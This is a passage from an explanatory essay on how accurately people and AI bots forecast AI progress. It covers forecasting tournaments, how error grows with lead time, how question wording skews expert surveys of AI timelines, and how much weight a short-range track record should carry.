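The institute acknowledged that its comparison becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age, and planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026.

### Metaculus's professionals against bots

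Metaculus gives people and AI systems the same questions at the same time, which avoids the problem of old human forecasts. Its spring 2026 tournament had 173 bots. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the questions, and Metaculus compared their pooled forecast with that of ten leading bots. It chose those bots by their results on the other questions.

The bots scored 1.25 points per question below the professionals, with a 95% interval from 4.87 points below to 2.37 above. In the second quarter of 2025, they had scored 20 points below. On a yes/no question, a gap of 20 points means giving about 18% less probability to the actual outcome, and a gap of 1.25 points means giving about 1% less. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but when the bots did better, it was often by a larger margin.

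The narrow result depends on pooling, since individually nine of the ten professionals outscored every bot. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* also put the best humans ahead, at 36 points to 31, but its AI figure comes from extending a trend to July 2026 and adding nine months of progress to account for the extra software that specialised bots use. Teams of two to ten bots did about equally well, and larger teams did worse as weaker bots joined.

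### Can AI systems forecast AI progress?

None of these tests measures how well AI systems forecast AI progress. AI was one of 17 categories in Metaculus's tournament, which doesn't give a separate score for it. One of the questions was whether OpenAI would file to go public before March 15, 2026, which has little to do with how capable its models would be. ForecastBench separates data questions from market questions but doesn't score AI separately. Most questions that have resolved on either platform came due within months.

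AI systems may be worse at forecasting AI progress than at forecasting other subjects. Metaculus tells its in-house bots in their prompt that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo" because the world usually changes slowly. That is sensible advice for most of the tournament's questions, but it would have been poor for questions about MATH or the task time horizon. A model also learns about AI mainly from text written before its release, so without a good search tool it may underestimate what current systems can do.

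On ForecastBench, the best AI systems improved slightly on market prices that were already accurate. Metaculus and the prediction markets also have forecasts for when human-level AI will arrive, but nobody knows whether those are accurate. An AI system that stays close to them could be badly wrong if they are.

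## How accuracy changes with lead time

Most of the AI forecasts scored so far came due within a year or two, but an AI timeline can run for decades, so it matters how quickly forecasts get worse as lead time grows. Metaculus's overall record looks reassuring. In early 2023, its track-record page gave these average Brier scores for yes/no questions on all subjects.

| Time before resolution | Questions | Metaculus Prediction | Community Prediction |
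|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,710 | 0.087 | 0.092 |
| 1 month | 1,463 | 0.106 | 0.112 |
| 6 months | 777 | 0.109 | 0.127 |
| 1 year | 334 | 0.111 | 0.145 |
| 3 years | 57 | 0.104 | 0.133 |
| 5 years | 8 | 0.182 | 0.278 |

As lead time grows from one month to three years, the Metaculus Prediction doesn't get less accurate, and the Community Prediction gets only a little less accurate. But each row covers a different set of questions. Only 57 questions had been open for three years when they resolved, and only eight for five years. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* warns that the site has no record yet on long-range questions.

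Long questions also resolve yes somewhat less often, which lowers their Brier scores even when forecasters have no skill. Suppose 40% of short questions and 10% of long ones resolve yes. Someone who always forecasts those percentages will score 0.24 on the short questions and 0.09 on the long ones. A forecaster who halves the score on short questions but still forecasts 10% on every long one will score 0.12 and 0.09, and so will look more accurate on the long questions despite having no insight into them.

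The long questions that have resolved are also an unrepresentative sample. Metaculus opened in 2015, so any question scored five years out must date from the site's first few years and have resolved by early 2023. A 2017 question about whether something would happen by 2030 could normally appear in the table only if the event happened early.

There is even less data on AI questions. A month before resolution, on 40 questions, the Community Prediction scored 0.205 and the Metaculus Prediction 0.142 (lower is better). A year before, on 13 questions, they scored 0.254 and 0.107. The Community Prediction was less accurate at the longer lead time and the Metaculus Prediction was more accurate, so 13 questions are too few to show how accuracy changes with lead time.

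### Following the same question through time

The same puzzle appears on PredictionBook, a hobbyist site with much older forecasts. Dillon (2021), in *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, scored about 47,500 predictions from it. The average Brier score was 0.162 for lead times under a year, 0.149 for three to five years, and 0.140 beyond five years, so the forecasts with the longest lead times did best.

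Dillon thinks the most likely explanation is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern across a whole dataset reverses within its parts. Any given question may be harder to forecast from further away, but the questions people choose to ask that take longer to resolve may be easier from the start. Comparing forecasts only with others on the same question can test this. An earlier analysis that Dillon drew on made this comparison for PredictionBook and Metaculus, and forecasts generally improved as resolution approached. Another check removed differences in difficulty between questions by subtracting each question's average score from the scores of its individual forecasts. Forecasts made further ahead again did worse on both sites, though the effect was very small.

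These records can't show how far ahead people can forecast. The earlier analysis estimated the lead time at which Metaculus forecasts become no better than guessing. One curve gave about 3.6 years and another gave 75 days, although both fitted the data almost equally well.

Dillon also found that events on both sites happened less often than people forecast, and that the gap grew with lead time. He fitted a rough correction for PredictionBook users with at least 25 predictions, which lowers a 60% forecast to about 55% for events less than a year away and to only 41% for events more than five years away. He suspects that people are reluctant to give a low probability to something that sounds plausible when it has years to happen.

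Forecasters with this habit would put too much probability on AI milestones several years away. But Dillon advises against applying the correction mechanically. It would have made many of the benchmark forecasts in earlier sections worse, because they were already too low.

### Why old long-range forecasts are so hard to grade

Luke Muehlhauser concluded in Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that older forecasts teach very little, so they do little to fill the gap even though their dates have passed. He found no study of varied forecasts made at least ten years ahead that avoided the weaknesses, such as vague wording, that Open Philanthropy saw in the study it funded. For example, a 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 leaves unclear whether a program that did well only on IQ tests would count.

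Even precisely worded forecasts can be hard to grade. A 1967 forecast predicted that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000, but the graders found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over. The forecasters also seem to have had little reason to try hard, because as far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the best-known exercises ever went back to check them.

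Muehlhauser thought the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock came closest to what he wanted. People often cite Tetlock's earlier study of political experts as showing that accuracy falls towards chance within five years. Muehlhauser checked the figures and found a smaller drop than he had assumed. By those figures, experts' forecasts accounted for about 16% of the variation in outcomes one to two years ahead, and about 13% at longer lead times, mostly three to five years. The drop was small partly because the experts' forecasts were not very accurate even one to two years ahead.

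In a later tournament of Tetlock's, ordinary forecasters were roughly no better than chance at picking the right side of 50% about 375 days before questions closed. Superforecasters did much better than chance, and were about as accurate at 375 days as at 125. But most forecasts looked only one to six months ahead, so the 375-day figures come from an unusual minority of them.

### Political forecasts over 25 years

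Tetlock had also collected some forecasts for 25 years ahead, the last of which came due in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored them in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. In 1988 and 1997, 47 participants estimated the probability that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within five, ten and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders, including successful secessions. For each date, the baseline in the table is a constant forecast equal to the share of events that had happened by then, which nobody could have known in advance.

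| Average Brier score | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: other participants | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: baseline | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: other participants | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: baseline | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

All the forecasters' scores get worse as lead time increases, but so do the baselines' scores, because more of the events have time to happen. On nuclear weapons, the specialists' error was about two-thirds below the baseline at ten years and half below it at 25. On borders, everyone's advantage over the baseline shrank from about 36% to 12%. We therefore can't tell how much to discount a forecast just from knowing that it looks 25 years ahead.

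The specialists' success on nuclear weapons came partly from judging which countries would get them, not only from caution. They gave an average probability of 72% to countries that went on to declare themselves nuclear powers within 25 years, and 9% to the rest. The other participants gave 52% and 13%.

Tetlock and colleagues also report that accuracy fell more slowly on the subject where specialists had an edge at shorter lead times. If that held generally, it would be a good reason to trust people with strong short-range records on long-range questions. But they compared only two subjects, and the nuclear result depends on three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea. They also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance. Participants spent about a minute on each country. The study is good evidence that some skill can last 25 years, but it can't show how often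 that happens.

The study also shows how a good record on rare events can mislead. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave an average chance of 5% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, while the others gave 13%. Nobody did, so the specialists got the better scores. If someone had, the specialists would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73, and a logarithmic score would have penalized them more heavily. Similarly, a forecaster who gives human-level AI a very low chance each year will have an excellent record on that question until the year it arrives.

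### How errors grow along a trend

When a quantity follows a trend, mathematics can give a more definite answer. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how fast errors should grow when people extend past trends in the cost of a technology. They assume that

y(s) = y(s − 1) + μ + n(s),

where y(s) is the logarithm of the cost in year s, μ is the average yearly change, and n(s) is a random shock with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of K. This is a random walk with drift. The shocks accumulate, so an unusually good year lowers the expected cost in every later year too.

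A forecaster averages the last m yearly changes to estimate μ, then extends that rate t years ahead. The forecast can go wrong because of new shocks, and because the estimated rate was off to begin with. Over t years, the new shocks add a variance of K²t. The estimated rate has a variance of K²/m, and the forecaster multiplies the rate by t, which adds K²t²/m. The total is

error variance = K²(t + t²/m).

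With m = 5, the variance is 1.2K² at one year and 30K² at ten years. That is 25 times as large, so the standard error, which is the square root of the variance, is five times as large. The table shows how the standard error grows with lead time, relative to a one-year forecast from the same amount of data.

| Years ahead | 5 past changes | 20 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
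| 5 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| 20 | 9.1 | 6.2 |

When the lead time t is much shorter than m, the length of the record used to fit the trend, most of the forecast error comes from new shocks and grows roughly with the square root of t. When t is much longer than m, most of the error comes from estimating the wrong slope, and doubling the lead time nearly doubles the error.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, plastics and beer. From each past year, they forecast up to 20 years ahead using only the previous five yearly changes, which produced 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with lead time about as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The simple model treats each year's shock as independent, but in the data good years tended to follow good years. The forecaster also has to estimate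 K, and doing so from only five changes doubles the expected squared error relative to the estimate. Together, these two problems make typical errors about twice what the formula gives with the estimated K.

Their test favours trend lines in one respect, because they dropped 13 of their 66 technologies for showing no statistically significant improvement over the full period. The 13 included nuclear power, whose cost rose. A forecaster at the start wouldn't have known which ones to drop.

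Farmer and Lafond built on work by Nagy and colleagues (2013), who had compared several forecasting rules on a similar dataset. A generalised Moore's law, in which costs fall by a steady percentage each year, performed about as well as Wright's law, in which costs fall by a steady percentage each time total production doubles. They also found that errors grew steadily with lead time, with the square root of the logarithmic error rising by about 2.5% a year, according to their abstract as quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019).

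*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) repeated the comparison using Farmer and Lafond's method and found that Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's law. The two rules usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts, so agreement between a forecast based on dates and one based on production is weak evidence that either is right.

### Counting lead time in doublings

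The formula measures lead time in years, but AI now changes much more in a year than it used to. The table compares the task time horizon's doubling time from 2019 to 2025, which was seven months, with the 3.6 months that METR reported in November 2026.

| Lead time | Doublings at 7 months each | Doublings at 3.6 months each |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| 1 year | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 2 years | 3.4 | 6.7 |
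| 5 years | 8.6 | 16.7 |

A one-year forecast now covers about as much change as a two-year forecast did at the older pace, so it may make more sense to measure lead time in doublings than in years. If so, a good record on one-year forecasts from the slower period covers only 1.7 doublings, which makes it a guide to roughly the next six months.

Farmer and Lafond's data give some support to this idea. The technologies that improved fastest were also the most erratic, with K rising almost in proportion to the rate of improvement. If the rate and K both double, the error of a one-year forecast doubles too. But at the original pace, a two-year forecast based on five past changes would have only 1.5 times the error of a one-year forecast, so counting doublings might even understate how much harder one-year forecasts have become. This extrapolates well beyond the data, though. The fastest-improving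 technology in the set was DNA sequencing, whose cost halved about every ten months, and both AI doubling times are shorter. Nobody appears to have tested whether errors in AI forecasts depend more on doublings or on years.

Faster growth also makes it harder to choose how much history to use. The time horizon data since 2019 give about seven yearly changes, and the data since the 2024 speed-up give about three. For the same K, using three changes instead of seven raises the standard error of a four-year forecast by about a fifth. If the old rate no longer applies, that increase is small compared with the error from using it, because four-year forecasts based on the two doubling times in the table differ by 6.5 doublings, or a factor of about 88. If the faster rate is temporary, a forecast based on the recent data will be too high by a similar amount.

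The formula also assumes that the forecaster knows the present value exactly, which isn't always true in AI. By February 2023, Metaculus had asked a group of professional forecasters how much computation the largest AI training run would use by various dates. Their median for 2023 was 6.5 × 10²⁴ operations, but Google's Gemini Ultra used about 5 × 10²⁵, nearly eight times as many. Their median for 2025 was 2.9 × 10²⁵, but xAI's Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶, 17 times as many. The forecasts were too low by 2.9 doublings for 2023 and 4.1 for 2025, so most of the error was already there within a year. Someone who expected errors to start small and grow with lead time would have been far too confident about 2023.

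Doublings are also the wrong unit for measuring lead time when the thing being forecast doesn't speed up along with the models. Elections still come on schedule, and legislatures, courts and power-plant builders won't necessarily work twice as fast because the models' time horizon doubles twice as often. Three years may be a very long lead time for forecasting when AI *could* do most office work, but still quite a short one for forecasting when most offices will have handed that work over.

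## How the wording of a question changes the forecast

Forecasters can reasonably give different dates for when AI could do office work and when offices will hand it over. But researchers also give dates decades apart for what looks like the same event, depending on how the question is worded. The best evidence comes from AI Impacts, which since 2016 has run four surveys of researchers who published at leading machine-learning conferences.

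### Every task or every occupation

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017) asked most of the researchers they surveyed when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers (their definition of HLMI). They asked the rest when machines would be able to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions were about what machines could do, whether or not anyone used them to do it. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*) repeated both questions in 2022 and 2023. The table gives the year in which the combined forecast reached 50%.

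| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the date forecast for all occupations should be no later than the date for all tasks. The 2016 answers were inconsistent even for a single job. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the median researcher gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task in 40 years, but gave the same chance for AI research alone in 50 years. For the chance within 20 years, the median answers were 10% for every task and 0.01% for every occupation.

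Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers differ. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after several others about particular jobs, including one in which respondents named a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of a job that is hard to automate may have made full automation seem further off. In 2023 respondents most often named computer and mathematical work, ahead of health care and management. Some may also have thought the occupations question was about employers actually replacing workers, despite the instructions.

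### A year or a probability

AI Impacts also asked half of its respondents for the years by which the chance of HLMI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half for the chance within 10, 20 and 50 years. Both sets of answers are points on the same curve, but in 2023 the people who gave years put a 50% chance 17 years away, while the answers of those who gave probabilities implied 34 years.

Wording also has a large effect on near-term forecasts. If the chance is the same every year, a median of 17 years implies about a 25% chance within seven years, and a median of 34 years implies 13%. The 2023 median for automating every occupation was 93 years away, which implies 5%. A government planning for 2030 could get any of these three numbers from the same survey.

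Nobody knows which wording gives more accurate forecasts, so Grace and colleagues combined both with equal weight. In a third approach, they asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level ability their own field had covered since they joined it. Extending that rate gave a median of 19 years.

Changes between surveys are more informative, provided the wording stays the same. The forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. Even the 2023 framing that produced the later date put HLMI sooner than the combined 2022 forecast did. But someone who compared the 2022 date for tasks with the 2023 date for occupations would conclude that researchers had become much more sceptical.

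Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that drawing a single curve from such answers requires judgment both in fitting a distribution to each person's answers and in combining the distributions. With equal weight on the questions about tasks and occupations, the median expert gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Equal weighting avoids choosing the wording that suits one's argument, but the average of two inconsistent answers isn't necessarily close to the truth.

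### Grading the milestones

The researchers surveyed in 2016 also predicted dates for 32 narrower milestones. Levermore (2023) judged that AI had met ten of them by February 2023 but did not record when, so the table gives the latest possible date for those ten. The last row comes from the later surveys.

| Milestone | Median date | Met |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | By February 2023 |
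| Sort unfamiliar objects into groups | Around the end of 2020 | By February 2023 |
| Sort much longer lists of numbers than in training | 2021 | By February 2023 |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | By February 2023 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | By February 2023 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | By February 2023 |
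| Write simple Python programs from a specification and examples | 2026 | By February 2023 |
| Transcribe speech as well as a typical person | 2026 | By February 2023 |
| Make a video of a scene from a new angle | 2026 | By February 2023 |
| Explain its moves in computer games | 2026 | By February 2023 |
| Solve a long-standing mathematics problem | 2050 (2023 survey), about 2054 (2024 survey) | November 2026 |

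Six of the ten milestones from 2016 came at least three years before their median dates, and the mathematics problem came more than 20 years early. But the table includes only milestones that have been met. It leaves out those that are overdue, so on its own it makes researchers look far too pessimistic. The same omission affects Metaculus's date questions.

Levermore's full list of 32 milestones, by contrast, shows no clear tendency for the forecasts to be too slow or too fast. The survey defined a task as feasible if a leading lab could do it within a year of deciding to, so Levermore allowed one year for the work and graded the forecasts of what would be feasible 5.5 years after the survey. Researchers had given eight milestones at least a 50% chance by then, and AI had met only four of them. The other four were folding laundry and three kinds of video-game play. Across all 32, Levermore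 estimates that researchers expected AI to meet about nine, and it met ten.

The researchers' Brier score was 0.21. They would have scored worse if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long (about 0.27) or two-thirds as long (0.29), which supports their overall timing. But someone who knew only that ten of the 32 milestones would happen, and gave each one a 31% chance, would also have scored 0.21. The researchers did have some idea of which milestones would come first, because randomly swapping their forecasts among the milestones would raise the score to about 0.27 on average.

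The word "feasible" makes it uncertain how many milestones were met. If no AI has beaten the best human players at Angry Birds, that may be because no leading lab has tried. Levermore counted only public achievements, thinks this probably missed some, and gives a 90% interval of 7 to 15 for the number met. The researchers may therefore have expected somewhat faster progress than occurred, or much slower progress.

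Adding a small condition to a question can also turn a past achievement into one that is still years away. AlphaGo had already beaten a champion at Go when the survey went out, but the survey asked when AI would beat the best players after training on only as many games as they had played. AlphaGo had probably played 100 million games against itself, about 2,000 times as many as its human opponent. The median forecast was around the end of 2024, and Levermore judged the condition unmet.

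Repeating a question can also distort the forecast. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those from the 2016 survey and found that 15 of the dates had moved later, despite years of rapid progress. The surveys kept asking about tasks that AI had arguably already done. Respondents who are asked how many years a task will take can't give a date in the past, so the forecast date of a finished task moves later with every survey.

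The ten-year forecasts from 2016 reached their deadline in mid-2026, so we can now test the two date framings against each other. When asked how many years it would take for AI to have a 50% chance of writing a song good enough for the US Top 40, researchers said ten. Those asked for the probability within ten years said 27.5%. The first group's Brier score is 0.25 whether or not AI could do it in time, while the second group's is 0.53 if it could and 0.08 if it couldn't. In a sample of ten milestones, Levermore found that asking for probabilities gave later forecasts for five, the same for three and earlier ones for two, so the framing seems to matter less for narrow tasks than for HLMI. Nobody appears to have graded all 32 milestones under both framings.

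### The Riemann hypothesis

In an earlier version of the 2023 results, under the same title, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported a forecast of 27 years for AI to solve a long-standing mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, the longest forecast for any of 39 tasks. When AI Impacts asked again in December 2024, the median answer from more than 1,000 researchers was about 2054, according to Todd.

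In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and one of the Millennium problems. If the 2024 respondents thought the chance was the same every year, they would have given about 4% to a solution by then. People who forecast this particular problem were also wrong, though by less. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as noting that a week earlier forecasters still put the proof at 2035.

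A strict grader could refuse to count the proof, because the survey's full wording requires AI to solve a problem from a list "without more input from humans", and Alpöge guided the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) says that human researchers still supply the initial strategies in such work. The proof met the milestone in the sense most readers would care about, and a forecast of 2054 looks bad either way, but a grader settling a bet would need to decide how much human guidance to allow.

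A related milestone remains harder to judge. It requires AI to prove theorems worthy of top journals "routinely and autonomously", and to come up with the theorems itself. Proving the Riemann hypothesis would not meet the second requirement, because a person proposed it. The median forecast for this milestone was 2059 in 2016 and 2045 in 2023.

The Riemann hypothesis made an excellent forecasting question in one respect. Everyone knew in advance exactly what had to be proved, and computers could check every step, so the matter was settled within days. The Millennium problem that AI seems to have solved in September has not been settled as quickly. The questions of when AI solves a problem, when experts accept the solution and when someone collects the prize could have three different answers.

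### Scores and effects in the world

Benchmark questions usually resolve quickly too, but people who agree about scores may disagree about what those scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. A crucial difference between them is how closely they think benchmarks track progress towards human-level AI. They might give the same forecast for next year's scores, but their forecasts about work or revenue could differ.

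The outcome of a benchmark question also depends on which models someone has tested. In the AI Digest survey, the RE-Bench outcome came from running Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if someone had tested them. If so, the median forecast looked right but was too low.

Questions about effects in the world are easier to misread. The same survey asked for AI companies' annualised revenue, meaning their current monthly rate times twelve. Of the 33 people who explained their revenue forecasts, nine clearly used this measure, two clearly forecast revenue for the whole year, and the rest were vague. The two measures differ greatly for companies growing this fast. If annualised revenue rose at a steady percentage rate from $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion over the year, total revenue for the year would be about $15.4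 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion, which was far too low for annualised revenue, would have been nearly right for that total. Epoch AI doubts that many people misread the question, since the survey gave past figures as annualised revenue and people who multiplied those would have forecast the right measure.

Percentages can mislead forecasters in a different way. Todd says he didn't fully appreciate in early 2025 that going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can be as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees a score rise from 2% to 4% in six months may add two points and forecast 6% for the next six months. If the score is doubling every six months, it will reach 8% by then and 32% a year later. Todd forecast 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, and AI passed that a year early. Organisers can reduce this error by showing past scores on a log-odds scale next to the percentages,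 so that forecasters see the steady trend before the percentages start to rise quickly.

### Bundled definitions of AGI

Metaculus's question about "weakly general AI" uses four tests as a measure of general ability. A single system has to pass a fairly demanding Turing test, score at least 90% on a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns, beat about three-quarters of students on the math section of the SAT college entrance exam, and explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play. It must also be unified enough to, for example, explain its reasoning on the exam. The question about the first general AI adds harder requirements, including assembling a model car, so its later date partly reflects the difficulty of robotics.

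The median forecast date for weakly general AI fell from the early 2040s to the late 2020s during 2022. Because the question combines four tests, it is hard to tell what forecasters changed their minds about. Suppose each test has an 80% chance of being passed by some date. The chance of passing all four is only 41% if the tests are independent, but 80% if one breakthrough would settle them all. Forecasters who agree about each test can therefore give very different forecasts for the combined question.

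The date also depends on whichever of the four tests AI passes last. If only the test on a 1984 video game remains, further progress on the other three doesn't change the date, and the forecast depends on whether anyone bothers to train a general-purpose system on that game. A forecaster who does well on this question may understand AI research or may only have guessed correctly that nobody would bother. Separate questions on the four tests would distinguish these two cases.

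### When a panel decides

In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panellists whether more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, and costs no more than five times as much as a person. The median expert gave such agreement an 80% chance and, if it happens, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median date of 2047.

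The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that the panel would agree before 2100, as the question told them to. They thought there was a 20% chance that it wouldn't. Without that assumption, the chance by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%. The experts' 75% date was 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% around 2057 or 2058, about seven years later than the original median. This calculation treats the medians as one person's view, which they may not be.

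LEAP's definition is also easier to meet than AI Impacts' HLMI, which covers physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people. Yet the researchers surveyed in 2023 expected HLMI by 2047, three years before the LEAP experts expected the easier standard to be met. The two surveys asked different people, but LEAP's use of a panel to decide whether AGI exists may explain some of the gap. The panel might take years to agree after a system first meets the criteria, and forecasters have to predict that delay as well as the technology.

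A panel can apply a definition that no single test captures and handle cases that the organisers didn't foresee, so it suits a question about AGI better than a video game does. But its members may change their standard for AGI, and the organisers may replace some of them before 2100. LEAP's question about an eight-hour task time horizon avoids these problems, but it is much narrower.

### Criteria that lapse

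In the AI Digest survey, the median respondent gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion from medium to high in 2025. OpenAI stopped rating persuasion that April, so nobody could check the forecast.

Cancelling a question does little harm if the reason is unrelated to its answer, but it can distort the track record if organisers stop measuring something because it has changed a lot. Cancellation removes a case of fast progress when a company retires a benchmark because its models are close to a perfect score, and a case of slow progress when a company abandons a product that doesn't work. On the remaining questions, forecasters can then look unbiased, or biased in the opposite direction from their real bias.

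Metaculus's Turing test criterion refers to the kind of test that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest last held in 2019, so whoever resolves the question has to judge what would have won. Organisers can avoid some of this guesswork by saving a copy of the criteria, naming a substitute source, and deciding beforehand what happens if the original source and the substitute both disappear.

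### Rewriting a vague claim

Suppose Ruth says in December 2026, "AI will be able to do most office work in a few years." She might mean what AI will be capable of or what will happen to jobs. "Most" could refer to tasks, working hours or occupations, and "a few years" could mean by 2028 or by 2033. Three questions specify what she left unclear.

| Question | Who settles it | If the source changes |
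|---|---|---|
| What is the longest 80% task time horizon that METR will have published for any AI by the end of 2028? | METR's central estimate | If METR says only that the horizon exceeds some length, organisers score the forecast up to that length |
| In January 2029, will the best of three named AI systems do at least half of 200 office assignments as well as the employees who originally did them? | Managers who don't know which work is whose | If a company has withdrawn its system, organisers test its closest successor |
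| By what percentage will US office and administrative support jobs change between May 2026 and May 2029? | The Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual survey of occupations | If the bureau redefines the category, organisers add up the job titles that were in it in 2026 |

Ruth can extend an existing trend to answer the first question, but the question concerns software more than office work. Its rule for very long horizons matters because METR has already had trouble measuring the strongest models. Cancelling the question when a horizon is too long to measure would exclude the outcomes in which AI improves fastest.

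The second is closest to what she said. The organisers have to draw the assignments at random from a wide range of offices, because she could be right about spreadsheets and wrong about everything else. They also have to promise to run the test whatever happens, so that the question can resolve no as well as yes. They should ask her for the chance of a yes in January 2029 and the date at which that chance would reach 50%. If she says 30% and "the end of 2028", her answers conflict, and she can fix them before anyone scores her.

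The third question is about something she may not have meant to predict. Ruth could answer 70% to the second question and still expect office jobs to fall by only 3%, because companies may adopt AI slowly or find more work for the same people. A large fall wouldn't prove her right either, since a recession could cause one.

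## Inferring an AI timeline from a short-range record

A reader can use the scores of short-range forecasts to estimate a date for human-level AI in several ways. One is to adopt the timelines of the people who scored best. Another is to shift a published timeline to offset past errors. Scenario writers can also measure how fast events are following their scenario and stretch its remaining dates to match.

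### Trusting the people who scored well

Sarma and colleagues want organisers to track the accuracy of each type of forecaster, and call the results key to deciding how much weight to give longer-range forecasts. They point to a 2011–2015 US government tournament where this kind of tracking identified people who did substantially better than baselines. But identifying accurate forecasters changes a timeline only if their long-range views differ from everyone else's.

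The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions from its 2022 tournament with their estimates of various risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. More accurate forecasters didn't give consistently higher or lower estimates of risk.

Skill and long-range views could still be related, because 38 questions measure skill imprecisely. If the true correlation is 0.3, but only a quarter of the variation in people's scores comes from skill and the rest is luck, the measured correlation would be about 0.15. That is around the smallest correlation that would be statistically significant with 169 people. Only four of the questions were about AI capabilities, and someone can expect human-level AI soon but also expect it to be safe. Even a strong correlation would have shown only that accurate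 forecasters agree about 2100, and they could all be wrong.

The AI Digest survey allows a more direct test, because the same people forecast AI benchmarks and gave dates for HLMI. Those who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores, but Epoch AI found that they forecast about as well as those who expected it later. Individual forecasting scores ran from about −6 to 2, with higher scores being better. The short-timeline group averaged −0.014 and the other group 0.059. If the groups were equally good forecasters, a gap at least this large would occur about 39% of the time (p = 0.39).

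We can't learn much from this comparison about people with really long timelines, since 90% of the respondents expected HLMI by 2040. It also covers only five benchmarks in a single year, and AI systems that do well on one tend to do well on the others. The p-value accounts for chance in who answered the survey, but not in which year it covered. In a year of very fast or very slow progress, one group might have done clearly better.

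### How much should four AI results count?

The tournament's AI questions did separate two groups. A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an outcome favours one forecaster over another. It is the probability that one gave to what happened, divided by the probability that the other gave. The experts gave the actual MATH score 21.4% and the superforecasters gave it 9.3%, so that result favours the experts by 2.3 to 1. For all four outcomes together (MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the Olympiad gold), the ratios multiply to

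2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65.

A reader who started with no preference between the groups would now be over 98% confident that the experts had the better understanding of AI progress.

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the four outcomes are independent, but they all depended on how quickly language models learned to reason. If that one development settled all four, they count as a single event, for which a typical ratio is about 3 to 1, and the reader's confidence would be about 75%. If the four are worth about two independent events, the ratio is 8 to 1. Four results are too few to determine the right ratio, but 65 to 1 is surely too high.

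Whether the experts are weighted 65 to 1 or 3 to 1 matters little for the timeline. One of the tournament's unresolved questions was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. Weighting the groups equally gives 5%, weighting the experts 3 to 1 gives 7%, and weighting them 65 to 1 gives 8.9%, just under the 9% maximum for any weighting.

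A likelihood ratio can identify the better of two forecasts, but it can't show whether either was accurate. This is a serious limitation here because both groups did badly on the AI questions. If the outcomes were independent, the experts gave only a 0.2% chance to all four happening. Someone who gave each outcome a 50% chance would have beaten the experts by a likelihood ratio of 31 to 1. If both groups' probabilities were far too low, a reader may need an earlier date than either group gave.

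### Shifting dates to correct for past bias

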